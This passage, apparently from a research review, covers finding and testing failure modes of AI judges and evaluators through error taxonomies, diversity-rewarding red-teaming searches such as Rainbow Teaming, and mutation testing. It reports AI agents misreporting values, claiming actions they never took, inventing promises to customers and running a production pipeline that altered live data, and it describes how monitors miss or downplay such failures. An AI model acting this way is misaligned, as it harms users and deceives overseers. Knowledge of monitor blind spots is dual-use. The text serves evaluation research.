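Random guessing scores about 10%, so SEEED finds structure in errors it has never seen. The comparison with GPT-4o somewhat favours SEEED, because SEEED only has to group dialogues of a withheld type together, while GPT-4o has to name the type. On ABCEval, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots, SEEED reached 50% to 68% on withheld types, but that test set has only 44 dialogues.

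The summaries and the special training objective both seem to help. When Petrak and colleagues removed the system's components one after another, accuracy on withheld types in FEDI-Error fell from 31% to 16%, averaged over the three settings. With all of them removed, the system was an ordinary classifier trained on the dialogues. An embedding can therefore be trained to track failure modes, provided someone has already labelled enough failures.

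The experiment leaves out two of the hardest parts of discovery. Every dialogue ends with an error, so SEEED never has to distinguish a new kind of error from an unusual but good reply. SEEED also receives the number of error types in advance, which a developer looking for unknown failures doesn't have.

The definitions look good. For a withheld error type described as ignoring the other speaker, the language model wrote the name "Off-Topic Response" and a definition close to the original. But the test was easy, because Petrak and colleagues gave the model ten dialogues that SEEED had grouped correctly. At SEEED's accuracy of 22% to 39%, real groups would mix different types of error. SEEED could still suggest groups of errors for people to read, but a developer should check its categories before adding them to a list.

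### Turning a list into training data

Once developers have a list of failure modes, they can deliberately produce examples of each. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FORMALRX* for an evaluator that judges whether a mathematical statement in English and its translation into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, mean the same thing. Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed, but not that it is the intended one. One flawed translation changed "there exists a k" to "for every k". Others go wrong because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

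Wang and colleagues read about 2,000 mismatched pairs and refined their categories until new pairs "rarely introduced distinct error types". This stopping rule is an informal version of Good-Turing estimation, which would have used the number of categories seen only once to estimate how likely the next error was to be of a new type. The final list has 28 categories, including fallback categories that record only where the error is, such as in a premise or the conclusion, so every error fits a category by construction. Four of these fallback categories hold 32% of the eventual training examples, so the labels on those examples give little information about what went wrong.

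Claude Sonnet 4 then identified which categories could apply to each of 17,825 correct pairs and wrote one flawed Lean version per applicable category, producing 70,832 candidates. Lean accepted 56,673 of them as well formed, and 52,521 remained after the same model checked and relabelled them. Human reviewers checked 200 samples and found 98% of the labels correct, but in a separate study experts approved only 86% of the model's relabelling decisions.

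The table compares the evaluator, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the same model before this training. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Test set | Errors | Recall before | Recall after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-Test | Injected | 87% | 84% | 66% | 18% |
| ConsistencyCheck | Natural | 64% | 65% | 32% | 27% |
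| EPLA | Natural | 53% | 49% | 25% | 21% |

Training on 28 kinds of error hardly changed recall on any of the three sets. It mainly made the evaluator reject fewer correct translations, and this effect was much smaller on natural errors. The original model already flagged most of the correct statements in FormalRx-Test, so it had little recall left to gain there. At an equal false-alarm rate, which would be a fairer comparison, the trained evaluator would do much better than the original on injected errors but probably only slightly better on natural ones. EPLA also has some wrong labels, which could hide part of an improvement.

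Wang and colleagues also trained an evaluator on errors made by six simple rules, such as changing a constant or negating an equation, and it caught only 5.3% of the errors in FormalRx-Test. Its training set had about two flawed statements for every correct one, so a shortage of bad examples can't explain the result, as it might have for ProofVerifier. The 28-category training data had a large advantage, though, because the test errors came from the same process. The result shows that skill at spotting rule-made errors doesn't transfer to errors written by Claude. Running both evaluators on ConsistencyCheck would show which kind of training helps more with natural errors.

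### Does it help to balance the categories?

Injection lets a developer choose how many examples each category gets, but the FormalRx data are still uneven. The largest category, missing premises, has 7,243 examples, and the smallest, confusion between integration and differentiation, has 58. These counts mostly reflect how often Claude could apply each category to the available theorems and how many of the results passed the checks, so they may not match how often models make each mistake.

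In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) adjusted the mix of errors in data meant to train process reward models to find the first bad step in an argument. They started with chains of logical steps that a symbolic prover had verified, then corrupted one step in each chain. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true, but a corrupted step concludes that both are false. For most error types, the prover confirms that the bad conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The conclusion of a structural error, such as circular reasoning, may be true, so the system checks the order and direction of the steps instead. It then recalculates the rest of the chain from the corrupted step, and a language model turns the symbols into a short story.

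The resulting 20,000 examples cover 11 error types. The templates would have produced too many examples of a few common errors, so Chi and Wang made those errors less frequent. After this adjustment, the effective number of error types is 9.1, but three confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of" still make up 54% of the examples.

Chi and Wang tested their data by having a model write eight answers to each question and letting the trained reward model choose one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on seven reasoning tasks rose from 52.8% before training to 54.5% with 5,000 examples and 59.1% with 20,000. The F1 score for finding errors in mathematical solutions, a task outside the training data, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 and then 19.2, which is still very low. They acknowledge that the templates limit the variety of errors.

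These comparisons vary the amount of data, and Wang and colleagues' comparison with rule-made errors varies how the errors were made. Neither paper isolates the effect of balancing error categories. As with ProofVerifier's methods, isolating that effect would require fixed numbers of correct and flawed examples. Researchers could then train one evaluator on an even mix of categories and another on the frequencies found in real outputs, and compare their recall on natural errors in each category. An even mix might improve recall on rare failures but lower it on common ones, which an overall average would hide.

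Balancing also has drawbacks when some categories are small. Cutting every FormalRx category to 58 examples would leave 1,624 of the 52,521. Keeping the total the same would instead require using each of the 58 examples in the smallest category about 32 times. This repetition would raise exp(H) to its maximum of 28 without adding any new errors, so a developer who wants balance has to generate or collect more examples of the rare categories.

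## Red-teaming searches that reward variety

Red-teaming can provide more examples of rare failures. Testers search for inputs that make a model fail, either by hand or with a second model that writes the inputs. The target is usually a model that answers users, but developers can also search for an evaluator's own mistakes. Both kinds of failure can become training examples for an evaluator.

A search rewarded only for finding failures tends to settle on one weakness. Suppose a model gets 70% of counting questions and 40% of road sign questions wrong. A searcher that earns one point per wrong answer averages 0.7 points per question by asking only about counting, and any mixture of the two topics earns less. After a thousand questions, it has found about 700 counting failures and no road sign failures.

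One remedy is to give the searcher a different example to imitate each time. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a reward for staying close to the given example, measured by the cosine similarity of embeddings. This reward keeps the searcher near a list of examples that is already varied, so the variety of the results depends heavily on whoever wrote the list.

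### Training a model to ask hard questions

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, include variety in the reward when searching for failures in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A "questioner" model writes questions about an image, the target model answers them, and a third model checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Reinforcement learning then updates the questioner, while the target stays fixed.

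The reward for a question is

R = a(s + w) · V · (1 − C) − b(1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. The constants a and b set the sizes of the reward and of the penalty for invalid questions. A question therefore earns a positive reward only if it is valid and the target gets it wrong, and the size of that reward depends on two diversity terms:

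s = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to an earlier question that the target got wrong on the same image)

w = 1 / (1 + number of recorded questions, across all images, with the same opening).

The semantic term s uses embeddings of the questions. The lexical term w uses the first two word-pieces, so "How many" and "What color" count as different openings. If the most similar earlier failure has a similarity of 0.7 and the opening has appeared nine times, the terms add up to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the opening were new, the total would be 1.3.

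The ablation used 1,000 photographs, and the same 3-billion-parameter model served as both questioner and target. All three versions below kept the penalty for invalid questions.

| Diversity terms | Valid questions | Wrong answers to valid questions | Vendi score | Variety of openings | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.67% | 66.70% | 59.29 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Semantic only | 87.18% | 56.54% | 68.48 | 0.19 | 118 |
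| Semantic and lexical | 83.44% | 47.58% | 64.96 | 0.53 | 126 |

The Vendi score measures the spread of the questions' embeddings, and the variety of openings is the entropy of the questions' first two words. To count skills, Jain and colleagues had language models name what each valid question required, such as reading a label or judging which object is further left. They then grouped the names into a shared list and ignored any skill with 20 or fewer questions.

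Without either diversity term, the questioner produced the most failures but relied on a few templates. Multiplying the first two columns gives about 60 valid failures per 100 questions, compared with 40 when the reward included both terms. Including both terms reduced valid failures by a third and added 18 skills.

The semantic term did little to vary how questions opened, probably because it compares questions only within one image. A questioner could ask a "how many" question about every image without repeating itself on any one of them. The lexical term discourages this because it keeps a record across all the images.

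### Does a wider spread mean more kinds of failure?

Adding the semantic term raised both the Vendi score and the number of skills, so the spread of embeddings seems somewhat related to the range of weaknesses a search finds. But adding the lexical term lowered the Vendi score by 3.5 and raised the number of skills by another 8.

Other versions diverge more. When Jain and colleagues lengthened the opening from two word-pieces to three, the Vendi score rose to 82.71 and the number of skills fell to 109. The highest score, 85.41, came from a questioner that they had first fine-tuned on existing collections of hard questions. It also covered 109 skills, exactly as many as an untrained questioner with a score of 56.27. Across all 14 versions and baselines for this pair of models, the rank correlation between Vendi score and number of skills is only about 0.4. (Some of the scatter comes from the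 number of questions. The version that asked one question per image instead of two covered just 78 skills.)

Counting questions show why. "How many dogs are on the sofa?" and "How many traffic lights are behind the train?" are far apart in meaning, but a model may get both wrong because it can't count. Questions about the train's colour and its position are similar but test different abilities. A high Vendi score is therefore weak evidence that a search has found many different failures. A low score may still be a useful warning of repetition, since the two lowest scores went with only 99 and 103 skills.

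The number of skills is an imperfect count of failure modes. It includes skills from questions that the target answered correctly, and a skill describes what a question requires rather than how the answer went wrong. A model can miscount by overlooking a hidden object or by counting one object twice, and both errors would fall under the same skill. In their conclusion, Jain and colleagues describe a 16% rise in skills, from 109 to 126, as 16% more failures. Some of the failures are also doubtful, because people agreed with the automatic judgement of the answers only 75% of the time.

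A search that rewards variety still favours the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. The target failed about 50% of the time on the 11 skills that only Jain and colleagues' trained questioners reached, compared with about 28% on the six that only the simpler methods probed. A dataset built from such a search could leave out failures that are uncommon but serious.

A low failure rate can also mean that the searcher was weak. When a 3-billion-parameter questioner tested an 8-billion-parameter target on reading software interfaces, the target failed on 23.5% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter questioner raised that to 50.0%.

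### Filling a grid of categories

Another way to force variety is to fix the categories in advance and search for a good example of each. The usual method, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive, a grid with one cell per combination of categories. The search repeatedly modifies an example from the archive and puts the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse example. Even a very successful example can therefore replace only the one in its own cell.

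Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this to prompts that draw unsafe answers from language models. Their grid crossed ten risk categories with ten styles of request. At each step, the system picked a prompt from the grid and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrote the prompt to suit the new cell, and the target model answered it. A judge model then compared this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the system kept whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer.

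After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B. Searches that started from scratch each time instead of using the archive did worse. A prompt that works in one cell often needs only small changes to work in another, so each success makes the next easier to find.

That also means one weakness can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues' system normally discarded a rewritten prompt if its wording was too close to the original, which removed about 24% of the rewrites. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive became much more repetitive. A standard compression program shrank it to about a sixth of its size, compared with a third with the filter on. The grid alone didn't prevent the repetition, because one effective prompt can plausibly fit several of its overlapping categories.

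The cell labels are also uncertain, because Samvelyan and colleagues filed each prompt under the cell that the language model had aimed for, without checking that the result belonged there. A successor, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), uses judge models to classify each prompt and answer afterwards. It crosses 14 risk categories with 11 styles, for 154 cells, and trains four attacker models. An attacker's reward is the probability that the answer is unsafe, multiplied by the probabilities that the attempt has the requested category and style.

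| Search, against Llama 3.1 8B | Cells filled |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for success only | 58% |
| Also varied by embedding distance | 74% |
| Directed at cells of the grid | 96% |

Embedding distance helped here, but it left about a quarter of the grid empty. The directed search had an advantage because it was trained on the same categories that define the score. The ranking stayed the same in a check with an independent judge of style, though that check used a combined score for success and coverage instead of coverage alone. Filling more cells doesn't seem to have lowered quality. Dividing each search's total score by its number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.7 for all three searches, on a scale where 1 is most confidently unsafe.

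Coverage in this experiment counts any cell that contains a prompt, even if the target answered it fairly safely. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) distinguishes between cells a search has visited, cells where it has found a failure, and cells that developers have repaired. If developers have repaired a share ρ of the cells, at most 1 − ρ of them can still have serious failures, but ρ doesn't limit how severe the worst remaining failure is. In a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities, repairing 96% of the cells left one whose severity was 62% of the original maximum.

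### When a full grid covers only subjects

A full grid can contain many failure modes or just one, depending on what its axes describe. Samvelyan and colleagues also built an archive of trivia questions that a model gets wrong, with axes for the topic, the question word and the length. The search filled 97% of the cells, but all three axes describe the question, so the coverage figure doesn't show whether the wrong answers came from confused names, false premises or bad arithmetic.

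Many safety taxonomies have the same limitation. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts hazardous content into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups. Its abstract lists 12 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate and specialized advice, which are mostly subjects of harm. A dataset with equal numbers of examples in each category has an effective number of subjects of 12, but its effective number of failure modes is 1 if every example shows an assistant openly complying with a harmful request.

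*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares an earlier version of AILuminate's list with 17 other taxonomies and finds similar categories. Twelve of the 14 risk categories in Wang, Xue and colleagues' grid have nearly the same names as AILuminate's. AILuminate has no category specifically for lavish flattery or for false reports that a tool worked, two of the failures that MOOD's guards often missed.

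Such lists also shape the training data of evaluators. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven classes for a small safety classifier. Its developers merged hazards when public training data were too scarce or when two hazards shared features that a classifier could use. The second reason resembles grouping errors by whether training on one helps catch the other. But the classes are still defined by harm, so checking that each has enough examples wouldn't reveal whether those examples all go wrong in the same way.

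MLCommons (2026) describes a "mechanism-first" taxonomy of jailbreaks, which sorts attempts by how they work and gives each one exactly one category. Crossing it with the hazard list would give the grid a second axis for how the failure arises, which would show whether a dataset covers several mechanisms within each subject. The styles of request used by Wang, Xue and colleagues serve a similar purpose. The team observes that a style usually transfers easily from one risk category to another, and divides the work among its attackers by style for that reason.

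However, an evaluator reads outputs, and the style of a request is a property of the prompt. Several styles may draw the same openly harmful answer, and one style may draw both that answer and one that looks careful but omits a vital warning. The grid would need an axis for what is wrong with the output. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* moves in this direction by adding a group of failures specific to autonomous agents, including widening their own permissions, replacing their goals and gaming the measure of their success. These failures are separate from the subject of the task, because an agent could commit any of them while writing code, booking travel or managing accounts.

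A search can also start from a description of the failure. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes work at Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, that turns a loose idea such as sycophancy into a detailed rubric. Transluce then uses reinforcement learning to train an "investigator" model to find situations in which a target model behaves that way. Rare behaviours are difficult because the investigator almost never gets a reward, so Transluce uses a second model to provide a smoother signal. A developer could run one such search for each entry in a failure taxonomy to get examples of every listed mode the searches can elicit, but this wouldn't find modes missing from the list.

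### What varied failures are worth in training

A model retrained on the results of a search can look safer than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on safe answers to prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on prompts from three other archives. The share of prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still brought the share to 39%. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so testing on them couldn't show which weaknesses a new search would find.

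In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether variety helps. They searched for changes to lighting, camera angle and object positions that make robot-control models fail. One search rewarded only failure, while another also rewarded variety, using a grid based on the model's internal activations at the start of each attempt. They then fine-tuned each model on its occasional successes in the difficult scenes.

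| Model | Before | Random scenes | Failure-only search | Failure and variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

The figures are success rates averaged over the standard tasks and three sets of held-out scenes, one from each search method. On the first two models, the failure-only search found about as many usable scenes as the varied search, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. The varied scenes produced success rates 11 and 14 points higher, which the amount of data can't easily explain. This comparison separates the effect of variety from that of quantity better than ProofVerifier's ablation did. On π0.5, the varied search found more scenes, but its advantage was under 2 points.

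Zhao and colleagues trained robots rather than evaluators, and their grid tracks how a model represents a scene before it acts. Their result is therefore evidence for varying inputs by how the model represents them, which may differ from varying the ways it fails.

The closest test on an evaluator found no such benefit. Shihab and Afrin searched for wrong solutions that a process reward model scored above correct ones, stored them in an archive arranged by error type and size, and retrained the model on them. Before retraining, fresh searches succeeded on 8 of 54 held-out problems. Retraining on examples from the archive reduced this to between 2 and 4, while examples from a random search, an exhaustive search or a search for only the strongest failures reduced it to 2. However, all 20 failures that the archive search found for retraining were of the same type, so the archive provided little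 variety.

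## Testing AI judges with injected errors

A red-teaming search can reveal that an evaluator has a weakness, but not what share of each kind of error it catches. To measure that, a developer needs outputs with known errors. Software testers have long used mutation testing, in which they put small faults into a working program and count how many the tests detect. Researchers have recently begun to test AI judges the same way.

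### How mutation testing works

Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant, and the rule that produced it, such as "replace one comparison with another", is a mutation operator. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, uses a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
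        return a
    return b
```

| Version | smaller(1, 2) | smaller(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| "<" becomes ">" | 2, killed | 2, killed |
| "if" and its return deleted | 2, killed | 1, survives |
| "<" becomes "<=" | 1, survives | 1, survives |

No input can kill the last mutant. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the score, which *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) defines as

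mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants created − equivalent mutants).

A test suite containing only smaller(2, 1) scores 1/2. The programmer can see from the surviving mutant that the suite needs a test where the first number is smaller.

In mutation testing of an AI judge, the judge takes the place of the test suite. The developer inserts one error into each of a set of good outputs and counts each altered output, or mutant, as killed if the judge reports the error. If each mutation operator produces only one failure mode, the share of its mutants that are killed estimates the judge's recall on that failure mode.

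### A good average with a zero inside it

If n operators produce equally many mutants, a judge that misses every mutant from one operator can still catch (n − 1)/n of all mutants. With 11 operators, that is 91%.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a real case with almost exactly this average. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs by AI agents that look up results and order drugs in a simulated health-record system, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error. The table compares the benchmark's own grader, a stricter rule-based checker that examines each step, and a majority vote of six language models that read the whole run.

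| Injected error | Mutants | Grader | Step checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored lab result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped lab check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
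| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required lab check. The step checker found a similar mistake in nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed. In those nine, the agent decided that no order was needed without retrieving the lab result that would justify the decision.

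The separate scores also show which evaluators complement each other. The judges caught every wrong code that the step checker missed, which was all of them, and combining the two raised detection to 97%. This gain could not have been predicted from their averages of 71% and 87%.

Averaging over judges can hide problems too. MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

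### Judges of class diagrams

A domain class diagram shows the main concepts in a system, their attributes and the relationships between them. Several different diagrams can suit the same written description, so a judge's verdict can't simply be compared with a reference answer. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) reasoned that it is easier to make a given diagram worse than to define the best one. They started with 50 pairs of diagrams and descriptions and applied 11 operators, each designed to worsen a diagram in a particular way, which produced 547 altered diagrams, or mutants. They then tested six judges that list whatever is wrong with a diagram, using three language models with two prompts each.

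| Change to the diagram | Share killed |
|---|---|
| Remove an attribute | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified class | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible but unjustified attribute | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a technical class | 86.6% |
| Add a technical attribute | 92.6% |
| Add a class from another domain | 95.8% |
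| Add an attribute from another domain | 97.8% |

The judges were worst at noticing that something was missing, with an average of 69% on the three removals. They were best at noticing elements that had nothing to do with the system, and those two easy operators raise the average of the table from 77% to 81%. (The published overall figure is 82.4%. The operators have nearly equal numbers of mutants, so weighting can't explain the difference.)

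These figures depend on an automatic method for deciding whether a judge found the injected error. Delcourt and colleagues embedded a short description of the error, such as "the class Library is missing", and compared it with each of the judge's complaints. They counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 as a kill. On 209 judgements that people had labelled, 86% of the counted kills were real, and the method found 95% of the real ones. If those rates held for all the judgements, the true overall score would be about 75%. Embeddings are also poor at distinguishing opposites, as Frias's reversed instructions showed, so a complaint that the Library class is unnecessary might count as finding that it is missing.

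To see whether mutation scores agree with human evaluation, Delcourt and colleagues ran the same six judges on ten unaltered diagrams. Experts marked each of the judges' 428 complaints as valid or invalid. Across the six judges, the share of valid complaints correlated with the mutation score at 0.624, and 11 of the 15 pairs of judges ranked in the same order on both measures.

This is weak evidence because it comes from only six judges. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, and a random ranking would agree on at least 11 pairs about 14% of the time. The human standard was also uncertain, since two experts initially gave the same label to only 65% of the complaints and another annotator settled the rest.

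The two measures should sometimes rank judges differently, because one measures how many injected errors a judge finds and the other measures how many of its complaints are valid. GPT-5-mini detected the injected error in 86.6% of the mutants, almost as many as the best model (87.1%), but only 35.5% of its complaints about unaltered diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% for the best model. A judge that makes many complaints has more chances to match the injected error. One way to correct for this would be to compare the error description with the judge's complaints about the original diagram as well, and to give no credit for a match on the mutant if those complaints already match.

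### Comparing each fault with its clean original

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests AI judges on runs from a simulated support desk, with and without injected errors. A fixed script handles refund requests correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy, checking eligibility, refunding or escalating, and replying. To create a faulty run, a program changes one step of a correct run and replays it. The test set contains 100 clean trajectories and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. Five judges assessed all 400, giving 2,000 verdicts.

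One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six faults leave that reply unchanged. For example, an agent that issues a refund without checking eligibility sends the same reply as one that checked. The judge therefore received the same text for the faulty and clean runs. Its recall on these four faults ranged from 34% to 76%, but it flagged the clean versions just as often.

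Mohammadi measures real detection with paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

| Judge | Recall | False alarms | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Majority of three such checks | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
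| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |

The 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it has the best recall but no ability to tell good runs from bad. Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall would reveal this, but it would still overrate the judge that read only replies, giving it 0.28 instead of 0.16. That judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs in which a refund was due and only 10 of the other 66 clean runs. Some faults can occur only where a refund is due, so the faulty runs came disproportionately from cases that this judge tended to flag even without a fault.

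The step-checking judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, partly because it saw the steps and partly because it was asked to check them. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step but asked it only about the reply, Δ on those faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

The step-checking judge was weakest at checking the reply itself. One operator adds an invented promise to the reply, using one of four sentences, and the judge caught only 9 of 50 cases. It caught an apology mentioning a voucher all eight times, but the other three sentences only once in 42 cases. In one run it passed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere else in the record. Even one operator's score can therefore average near-perfect detection with near-total failure, so an operator needs many different wordings before its score is much evidence about a failure mode.

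Ghafouri used the same measure on the clinical agents. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and had a Δ of about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged. When judges saw the whole run, Δ over all errors rose to 0.75. Showing judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching misreported values, lowering Δ by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation makes a wrong number more convincing.

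### Do the operators match the errors that models make?

A judge can do well on every operator and still miss failures that nobody thought to inject. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir et al., 2026) tries to check for such gaps. It studies language models that look for memory bugs in C and C++ code and often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one example, a model correctly reported that a program used memory after freeing it, but identified the wrong line as the cause because it relied on an out-of-date comment.

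The VERA system has the model record its reasoning in a fixed format, with fields for the variables, the state of each piece of memory, the execution paths and the verdict. Eight checks then look for eight classes of failure, mostly using fixed rules. Thirteen mutation operators, grouped under the same eight classes, inject errors into the records.

To test whether their eight classes cover natural errors, Hu and colleagues gave three models 3,000 unaltered records written by six other models and asked them to describe anything wrong, without showing them the classes. The three models used 324 distinct labels a total of 41,365 times. Hu and colleagues could fit 313 of the labels into their classes. The other 11 accounted for 21 occurrences, or 0.05%, and about half of those were formatting mistakes.

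This is better evidence of coverage than ErrorAtlas had, because the classes come from a definition of memory bugs rather than from the errors being sorted. But the check is less independent than it looks from the 0.05%, because the classes closely follow the fields of the record, so an error in any field almost automatically belongs to a class. Errors that all three models miss also never get a label.

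The same study suggests that such oversights are common. The table shows recall on errors injected into records about memory used after it was freed, with false alarms in brackets. GPT-4.1 was one of the three labelling models, and in this test its prompt described each class of failure.

| Injected failure | VERA, using GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 53% (0%) | 62% (13%) |
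| Unsupported assumption | 33% (6%) | 34% (5%) |
| Invented execution path | 100% (0%) | 68% (0%) |
| Reliance on code that never runs | 91% (0%) | 35% (0%) |
| Missing step in the trace | 59% (0%) | 16% (2%) |
| Wrong change of memory state | 100% (1%) | 0% (9%) |
| Confusion between two names for one object | 17% (3%) | 17% (6%) |
| Verdict that contradicts the reasoning | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

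GPT-4.1 caught none of the wrong changes of state even when told to look for them, so it could easily have missed errors that no class describes. Using three models helps only if they miss different errors, and Tieman and Markou's results on shared wrong answers give reason to doubt that they do. The labellers also disagreed about how common each failure is, so their counts are a poor guide to the natural mix of errors. On the same 3,000 records, DeepSeek-V3 reported 2,205 verdicts that contradicted the reasoning, and GPT-4.1 reported 152.

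VERA's perfect scores are partly a result of the same team writing both the rules and the operators that insert errors. For example, one rule checks that every path mentioned in a record has been declared, and one operator inserts an undeclared path. But 91% of the path errors that the labelling models reported in natural records were vague conditions, which that rule, as described, doesn't check. In a more independent test of coverage, security experts who hadn't seen the classes would list the errors in ordinary explanations, and different experts would sort them.

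### Noticing an error and letting it pass

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tests how seriously judges take injected failures. An editing model inserted failures into real AI coding sessions, producing 2,904 trajectories. The five failure modes were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of safety and security problems. Sixteen models then scored each trajectory from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

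The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores. A single model's correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between failure modes. Deletions were among the easiest to score for nearly every model, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most.

Severity scores also reveal when a judge identifies a problem but treats it as minor. In one session, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2, while GPT-5.5 scored it 7. Whether a score of 2 counts as a detection depends on the developer's alarm threshold. Ghafouri found the same behaviour in yes-or-no verdicts. In a review of 40 runs that judges had called safe, the judges had noted in nine of their explanations that a reported value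 contradicted the health record.

Apollo Research warns that its test is circular, because language models also produced the reference scores. Those models were told what the editing model had inserted, and the team agreed with their scores in 99 of the 100 cases it reviewed by hand, but a judge still does well by agreeing with other language models. The judges were also told which failure mode to look for, so the results measure how well they grade a known kind of failure, which is easier than discovering an unexpected one.

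### Do mutants predict real faults?

Software researchers have asked for decades whether injected faults resemble real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated faults, called mutants, resembled real faults, but that faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They compared pairs of test suites that differed by one test, which exposed the real fault. They counted a fault as coupled to mutants if adding that test also killed more mutants, which was true of 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and mutation could not imitate the remaining 17%. Suites that killed more mutants also tended to catch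 more real faults, even when statement coverage was the same.

In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad used a stricter standard, calling a mutant strongly coupled to a fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. Only 10% of the 32,002 mutants met it, although 51% of the 144 faults had at least one such mutant. Mutation operators differed greatly, and keeping only those with a good record would have removed 81% of the mutants.

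The individual injected errors that a judge misses may be more informative than its overall score. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study of software tests by Papadakis and colleagues, in which mutation scores correlated only weakly with real-fault detection once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. Larger test suites catch more mutants and more real faults, much as a judge that makes more complaints catches more errors of both kinds. But *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), which analyses almost 15 million mutants, found that past high-priority faults were coupled with mutants, so a surviving mutant (an injected bug that the tests missed) could have warned developers before the real bug got through. These findings are compatible because a surviving mutant can point to a real gap even if the total score is a poor way to rank test suites,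 and the same may be true of judges.

There is much less evidence about judges themselves, and it is mixed. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 support cases in place of the script. The rule-based checks found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. A judge that checked every step caught 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. In the seven runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. None of the injected early stops followed this pattern, which made them easier to catch.

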